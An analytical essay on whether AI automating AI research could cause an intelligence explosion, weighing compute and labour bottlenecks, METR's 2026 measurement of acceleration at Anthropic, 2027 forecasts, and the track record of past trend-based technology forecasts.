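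## Bottlenecks when AI does the research

AI that could do AI research might find ways around the limits on data, checking and long tasks, such as training methods that need less text or agents that learn on the job. Some forecasters therefore treat AI's contribution to research as a driver that strengthens itself, since better AI does better research. Sceptics answer that research also needs inputs that no number of AI researchers can supply.

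### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow part of a job limits what anyone can gain by speeding up the rest. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the remainder goes at its old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI takes on 80% of the work in a ten-week research project. If it does that part ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. If it does that part instantly, the remaining 20% still takes two weeks, so the project is only five times faster.

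The law treats the slow part as fixed, but AI may learn to do some of that too. If the human share falls from 20% to 10%, the maximum speed-up doubles from fivefold to tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model where better technology both increases the research done per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. How long a bottleneck lasts then depends on how fast that share shrinks.

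Researchers can also change how they work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding had taken half of a researcher's time and each project needed a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would produce only twice as much code. As Kwa (2026) notes, a strict bottleneck elsewhere limits how much extra code people can produce. So either Anthropic's researchers now use code in place of other work, for example by testing an idea instead of thinking it through, or much of the new code is worth less. Kwa assumes that the code's quality hasn't changed and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

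### How easily one input replaces another

Economists describe the same problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are *complements*. A standard formula for research effort, F, is

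F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
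| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law when half of a job speeds up. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. At σ = 0.9, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by 512. So showing that compute and labour are complements doesn't by itself show that a shortage of compute will soon stop progress.

### What research needs besides researchers

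Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several inputs that could hold back AI research as AI labour grows. The most disputed is compute for experiments. One reason it could hold research back, discussed by the research group Forethought in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), is that some of the field's biggest advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), pay off only at large scale. A million AI researchers testing ideas on tiny models might discard the next such advance because it looked useless.

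Judgement about what to try can partly replace compute. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, raising the rate to one in ten helps as much as doubling the compute. But if AI agents are good at coding and poor at choosing what to try, they will use up scarce compute on bad ideas, and people will still have to choose the experiments.

Data may be less of a problem when AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If so, automated research would ease a data shortage, though it would help less in ungrounded domains, where someone still has to show which outputs are good.

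The time needed to train new systems is harder to avoid. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, name it as a possible limit. If a training run takes three months and each generation of AI has to design the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the AIs think. Developers could shorten the runs, but they would have to train smaller models or use more chips at once.

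### Estimates of how far labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with a fixed stock of chips. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. φ shows how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises F.

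If σ is above 1, progress can become explosive as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. A φ that high would mean that a fixed team of human researchers makes ever faster progress even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, comparing the compute each company used per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means that labour could easily replace compute. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero means that extra labour is almost useless without more experiments.

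The two estimates differ because calculation got cheaper while experiments at the frontier got more expensive. If the price of calculation falls to a quarter of its earlier level while the leading models grow tenfold, an experiment at a tenth of the leading model's size costs 2.5 times as much as before. Companies bought much more compute per employee over this period. If compute is measured in calculations, this suggests that they were substituting it for labor as it got cheaper. But the price of frontier experiments rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budget on them, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

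We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

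*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of r, the return to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r is 1.5, doubling research effort produces 1.5 doublings of software efficiency, or about a 2.8-fold increase. Progress can speed itself up if r is above 1 and AI labour can supply all the extra effort. But if research effort also requires compute, and labour accounts for only 55% of that effort, the return to labour alone is 0.66 to 1.05.

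Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole feedback loop. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without faster growth in staff or compute if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9% per point, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4-fold and a 15% gain to fourfold. In September 2026 they judged that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

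### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff measured the pace of progress inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

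The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

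The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the scatter in the scores under one method. The wider range shows that the choice of method alone can remove nearly all of the acceleration. Still, the result surprised people who had expected little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Results from Anthropic's unreleased models also strengthen the case for acceleration, because results from the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

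METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

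Outsiders can't check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include the details about bottlenecks. The public evidence is therefore strongest on whether benchmark scores are rising faster and weakest on whether they can keep doing so, which matters more to a forecaster.

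In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in public is a reason to take its judgement seriously, though it can't replace the missing evidence.

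### What a doubled pace implies

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
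2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If both matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings the figure to roughly ten.

Self-reports are poor evidence, so the speed-up of about 12x that Anthropic staff informally report gives the calculation only weak support. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what exactly the survey question was and how long people spent answering.

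If Cotra is right, the other inputs are already holding research back, because ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. Suppose algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and algorithms now improve three times as fast. A further doubling of labour would multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by √2 and raise the overall pace from 2 to 2.6 times the original pace, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

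Another possibility is that Anthropic also ran more experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both grow to four times what the old trend would have given, labour multiplies progress by 2.1 and compute by 1.9. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

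Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, so the exact share of the gain that came from compute is uncertain. A forecaster has to separate the contributions of AI labour and compute, even though one could credit AI with the whole gain for making the extra compute worth buying. The distinction matters because AI labour can keep growing after chips or money for experiments run short.

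### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days after METR's assessment. It predicts when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues all expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

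The AI Futures Project estimates from METR's figures that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. (Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives the same number.) This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the group had moved away from a year earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model did, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

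The new forecast combines several methods:

| Method | Main input | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in *research taste* (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift exponentially | Staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
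| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | Recent acceleration, with or without staff reports | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model | Assumes that a software feedback loop takes off | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The six methods share much of their evidence, so the fact that their dates fall within about eighteen months of one another is weaker confirmation than it seems. The full model uses METR's estimate directly. The research taste and Epoch index methods depend on the same recent acceleration, so a mistake in measuring it would bring all three dates forward. Davidson's model assumes the feedback loop that sceptics doubt. Only the staff reports and the automation graph provide largely separate evidence, and both come from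 Anthropic. The staff reports give the latest date, although Lifland and colleagues think people may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The February date needs particular caution. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Filtering therefore discards at least 96 of every 100 simulated futures and bases the date on the rest. If 4% was a fair starting estimate, METR's evidence would have to be at least 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one to make the large speed-up more probable. The all-developer figure of 1.4 would imply an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3, close to what Greenblatt had expected.

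Lifland and colleagues can reasonably reply that the 4% came from a faulty model, since many forecasters had underestimated AI progress, and they list possible faults. But if the model was wrong about how quickly AI speeds up research, its predictions for the next year may be wrong too. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 by November is slower growth than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by then.

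The filtered model also makes a strong assumption about AI's judgement. In its median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, in which models showed poor judgement. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgement, but METR's comments on unaided contributions suggest that people still make the most important choices.

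2027 could still be a reasonable forecast. Some of the methods leave out further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel also expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, partly because of its progress in mathematics. But agreement between the methods adds much less confidence than agreement between six separate measurements would.

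### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

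Their main disagreement is over the *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves itself with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. This requires each improvement to make the next one easier to reach, and the loop to run through many orders of magnitude before it fades. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months and thinks the evidence is too weak to give it a high probability. Whitfill and Wu cite 2024 work by Erdil and colleagues that found the returns to research might be high enough, though the evidence was mixed.

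Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speed-up. The labour this would take depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, whose value is uncertain. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, a twentyfold increase in research effort would take about 63 times the labour if σ is 2, or 400 times if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. These figures don't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

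Kokotajlo answers that developers are close to automating the whole research process and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, though he admits some uncertainty. AI now needs far more data than a person does, but he expects that limits like this would then disappear fairly quickly, leaving systems that learn fast from all kinds of experience.

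This is a good answer to the claim that today's need for data is permanent, since better algorithms can reduce it. It is less convincing about experiments and training time, which developers need to find those algorithms. METR's assessment supports Kokotajlo's view that the feedback loop has begun, but a doubled pace over one year, at a company whose compute was also growing, can't show whether the loop would continue with a fixed number of chips. A better test would be a developer whose research compute stopped growing while its AI labour kept increasing. If its algorithms kept improving at the faster rate, Erdil's main doubt would be much harder to defend.

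## How technology forecasts based on one trend have fared

Many forecasts that extrapolated technological trends are now old enough for researchers to check. Few of them were about machine intelligence, but they depended on the same five premises.

### Grading old forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts judged the results. The experts used a five-point scale, and a forecast passed if its average rating was at least "okay", meaning a good prediction of something that had happened (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

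About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list, so Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright argues that this is because computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. This is plausible, but a single list by two authors can't rule out other explanations.

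*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded 300 forecasts by their dates. A forecast succeeded if it missed by no more than 30% of its length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Forecasters who used quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while those who consulted experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

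*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects that also included population, energy and the economy. Overall, 35% succeeded. Forecasts that extrapolated measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on consulting experts only 16%. However, half of the 80 trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on population, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study.

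Mullins also concludes that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. This overstates how well the experts did, because the statistical test could show only whether a method was worse than guessing. Failing to show that a method was worse is not evidence that it was better.

Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

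| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for the year 2000 | Judges' average rating at least "okay" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300, about technology | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, of ten years or more | The same 30% rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for the year 2020 | A working system exists somewhere | 76% on average |

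### How the scoring changes the result

The gap between 14% and 76% for long-range forecasts is probably due more to differences in grading than to differences between the forecasters. Kott and Perconti counted a military forecast as true if a prototype had passed its tests in any country, a company was selling the system, or an armed force was trying it out. They also counted a technology that arrived fifteen years early. By this standard, a forecast that cars would drive themselves by 2020 was right because Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year, even though the forecast was badly wrong if the forecaster meant most cars.

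Vague wording leaves similar room for judgement. Albright's judges disagreed about items such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit". The 1964 study predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. Armies had already been using one, the bazooka, since 1942, so Mullins's team had to guess what the forecasters meant.

Graders also choose which forecasts to include. Mullins's team extracted 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could settle only 57% of them, and the rest may have had a different success rate. Kott and Perconti's list includes one writer's forecast that aircraft would carry powerful laser weapons and another's that they would not. Grading both sides of a disagreement pulls the average towards half marks regardless of the outcome. None of the four studies measured how many important technologies the forecasters had missed, so a forecaster could get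 a perfect score by predicting only developments that were almost certain to happen.

A percentage window also hides how errors grow with the length of the forecast. Mullins found similar success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, but a thirty-year forecast was allowed an error of up to nine years on each side, three times as much as a ten-year forecast.

In three of the studies, forecasts about information technology did better than forecasts about other things, even though the studies used different rules. Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons far from obvious. If Albright is right about steady trends, the pattern favours AI forecasts that extrapolate compute. But predicting that AI will replace researchers is very different from predicting that businesses will use computers, so the pattern gives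 less support to inferring such a milestone from compute.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasts of cost are easier to grade because they are numbers. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from his work on aircraft, relates cost to experience instead, with a constant percentage fall each time total production doubles:

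Moore: c = c₀ · e^(−at)

Wright: c = c₁ · x^(−w)

Here c is the cost of one unit, t is time, and x is the total number of units made so far. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to each technology.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. Each formula was fitted to the data before a chosen year, and its forecasts were compared with what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two described the past well but forecast badly, because its extra flexibility let it fit noise in the data.

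The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. For example, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the cost of a battery pack has fallen by 28% with each doubling of total production, and production has grown by 60% a year. At that rate, total production doubles about every year and a half, so Wright's law implies that costs fall by a steady 20% a year, as a version of Moore's law would.

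Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth slows. If cumulative battery production grew by only 10% a year, Wright's law would predict a 4% annual fall in cost, while Moore's law would still predict 20%. Forecasters who plot AI progress against time and those who plot it against compute face the same problem. Their curves agree as long as compute grows steadily, so past data can't show which one to trust once compute stops growing steadily.

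Agreement between the two laws' forecasts also provides little reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same direction and a similar size.

Forecasters using Wright's law must also decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* examined electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, and found that reasonable choices led to materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Suppose manufacturers have built 16 units of capacity, one of them a new design, and then build 15 more of the new design. If only experience with the new design lowers its cost, the relevant production has doubled four times, and at a 20% fall per doubling the cost drops by 59%. If experience with every design counts, production has slightly less than doubled, and the cost drops by 19%.

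Few forecasters test their methods on data held back from the fitting. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, read 327 papers in full. Only 25 met their criteria, which were clear descriptions of the method and the data, and a test of this kind.

### How forecast error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's law forecast should be at each distance. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year it changes by the average amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

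V = K²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and K is the standard deviation of those changes. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second, τ²/m, comes from measuring the trend imperfectly. The two terms are equal when a forecaster looks as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from not knowing the slope.

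In practice, a good or bad year tends to affect the next one, which makes errors larger. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a constant, θ:

V = K² · [−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

The solar panel forecast used 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10% and a K of 0.15, and set θ at 0.63. For ten years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 13.0 and the expression in square brackets is 32.9. Dividing that by 1 + θ² gives 23.5, and multiplying by K² gives a variance of 0.53, or a standard deviation of 0.73.

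Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the middle forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. Two standard deviations are a factor of 4.3 in either direction, so the 95% band runs from $0.07 to $1.29. Without the allowance for linked years, the band would run only from $0.10 to $0.89. By the end of 2023, Chinese factories were selling panels for less than $0.20 per watt, which is below the middle forecast but inside both bands.

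Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead. They had chosen θ to match the errors in these forecasts, so some agreement was inevitable, but the single value worked well at nearly every distance. At the longest distances, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

A timeline forecaster wants to know when a trend will reach a certain level, and the ranking of technologies changes when the error is in years. Applying the formula to Farmer and Lafond's figures gives these typical errors (one standard deviation) for forecasts ten years ahead:

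| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical error in cost | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 2% | 1.5-fold | 19 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 2.1-fold | 7 |
| Transistors | 39% | 3.2-fold | 2.3 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 114-fold | 5.6 |

Of the four technologies, aluminium has the most predictable cost, but the date it will reach a given cost is the hardest to predict. Forecasts for transistors have a much larger error in cost but a smaller one in years, because transistor costs fell so fast. DNA sequencing costs fell even faster, but the record has only 12 noisy yearly changes, so the date is less certain than for transistors. Like sequencing, most AI trends are fast and have a short record.

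### When costs fell faster than experts expected

Solar power is the best-known case of a trend that held while many experts doubted it. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars), according to Farmer and Lafond, and by 2013 the price had fallen about 2,330-fold. Yet the energy models that governments used to plan for the 2010s projected that solar costs would fall by an average of 2.6% a year, when they actually fell by about 15% a year.

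*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared both kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws were closer than the experts', and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But both kinds underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole sector.

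Experts forecast that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the price fell to that level in 2024. *Thirty years of climate mitigation* reviews a 1989 assessment of British energy options and finds that its analysts concentrated on what research might achieve and paid little attention to another driver of progress, the savings from mass production.

Forecasters may also be cautious for social reasons. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar had already fallen that fast. Adoption of renewable energy lagged behind the fall in costs because of politics and opposition from established companies. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated how far the price of panels would fall and still overestimated how quickly they would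 replace coal.

For several decades, by contrast, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond. Experts don't consistently err in one direction, so a forecaster can't correct their dates by always moving them earlier or always later.

### Trends that ended

Long trends usually depend on a series of inventions. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the exponential growth of computing as the sum of several S-curves, one for each new technology. Transistor counts also kept rising partly because companies kept paying for increasingly expensive chip factories. The cost of a factory doubled about every four years, which amounts to roughly a thousandfold increase over 40 years.

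Rapid growth in processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped. Intel's leading desktop chips went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to about 3 gigahertz in 2002, a rise of about 45% a year. At that rate they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2012, but the fastest desktop processors still run at only about 6 gigahertz.

Clock speeds stalled because of heat. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. When engineers shrank a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4, they could divide C and V by 1.4 and multiply f by 1.4. Each transistor then used half as much power, and since twice as many fitted in the same area, the heat per square millimetre didn't change. In the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage this way because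 too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. With V fixed, shrinking transistors and raising the clock speed by the same factors doubled the heat per square millimetre.

The driver continued, as transistors kept getting smaller. A Pentium 4 had 55 million transistors in 2002, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, on a chip about six times as large. But the relation between smaller transistors and faster clocks broke down, so the regularity premise failed. Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations in parallel, which suited neural networks very well. In 2002, a forecast of calculations per dollar would have done much better than a forecast of clock speed, which would have failed badly.

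Airliners stopped getting faster for a different reason, a lack of demand for speed. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. At that growth rate, airliners would fly at 20,000 kilometres an hour in 2026, but they still fly at about 900. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,000 kilometres an hour from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land. Most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a shorter flight. Better engines couldn't change that preference, and airlines used later improvements mainly to save fuel.

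Fusion power would generate electricity by joining atomic nuclei. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, the standard measure of a reactor's performance (fuel density times temperature times how long the fuel holds its heat) doubled roughly every two years, even though people often describe fusion as always thirty years away. In 1997, the European reactor JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Progress then depended on a much larger machine, ITER, whose partners first planned to switch it on in 2016 and now expect full fusion operation in 2039.

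Low funding explains part of this. A 1976 US government plan gave several dates for a demonstration fusion power plant, each tied to a budget. The plant would come in 1990 with the maximum useful effort, and the plan gave no date for the lowest level of funding. Congress never funded the faster versions, so the missed 1990 date doesn't show whether the physicists were right about what the money would have bought.

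Fusion also shows how a threshold can mislead. In December 2022, a US laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target that its lasers had hit with 2.05 megajoules. This was a scientific milestone, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has closely followed Wright's law, but that after about 2010 it fell faster with each doubling of experience. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have overestimated later launch costs.

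### Drivers that succeeded without the milestone

Many people expected cheap genome sequencing to transform medicine by revealing the causes of disease. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. This was a 200,000-fold fall, compared with about 1,400-fold if the cost had halved every two years. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has risen only from around 30 at the start of the century to around 50.

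Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Sequencing can help researchers find a gene involved in a disease, but they still have to find a molecule that acts on it safely and then test it on patients for years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If sequencing accounts for 2% of the cost of a new drug, making sequencing free saves only 2%. Amdahl's law also applies here, and the weak premise was that cheaper sequencing would be sufficient on its own.

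The driver was enough to produce milestones that depended more directly on sequencing. Doctors can now test a fetus for some genetic conditions using the mother's blood, and laboratories tracked new variants of the COVID-19 virus within days. A forecaster in 2001 could have used the same trend to predict these milestones well.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon overestimated the range of tasks that early AI methods could handle. In 1956, the Logic Theorist, a program he developed with two colleagues, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965, he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Early programs could search through the possibilities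 in a small, precisely defined problem, but that ability did little to help them understand a story or recognise a cup.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's date, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. Ray Kurzweil's forecast was much better. In 1990, he extrapolated the improving performance of chess programs and predicted that they would beat the best human by 2000. The dating premise was easy to meet because Kurzweil's measure was strength at chess, and a program only had to reach the champion's rating.

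Hans Moravec had no measure of general intelligence to project, so in *Mind Children* he projected computing speed. He estimated from the processing in the human retina that about ten trillion calculations a second would match a whole brain, and forecast that a supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator reached 36 trillion operations a second in 2002, and by the end of 2010 the fastest machine did about 2,500 trillion. The hardware forecast was too cautious, but no computer in 2010 had anything like human intelligence. Moravec's threshold left out what a machine would need in order to learn to use its hardware. He later revised his date to 2040, which may prove too late, since many current forecasts are earlier.

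### Which cases people remember

In these cases, forecasters predicted costs and machine performance better than they predicted what those improvements would make possible. This is consistent with the larger studies, but the comparison is rough because Farmer and Lafond measured errors in cost forecasts, while Fye and colleagues and Mullins counted hits and misses on dated events. A better test would use one rule to grade both kinds of forecast, made by the same people about the same technologies.

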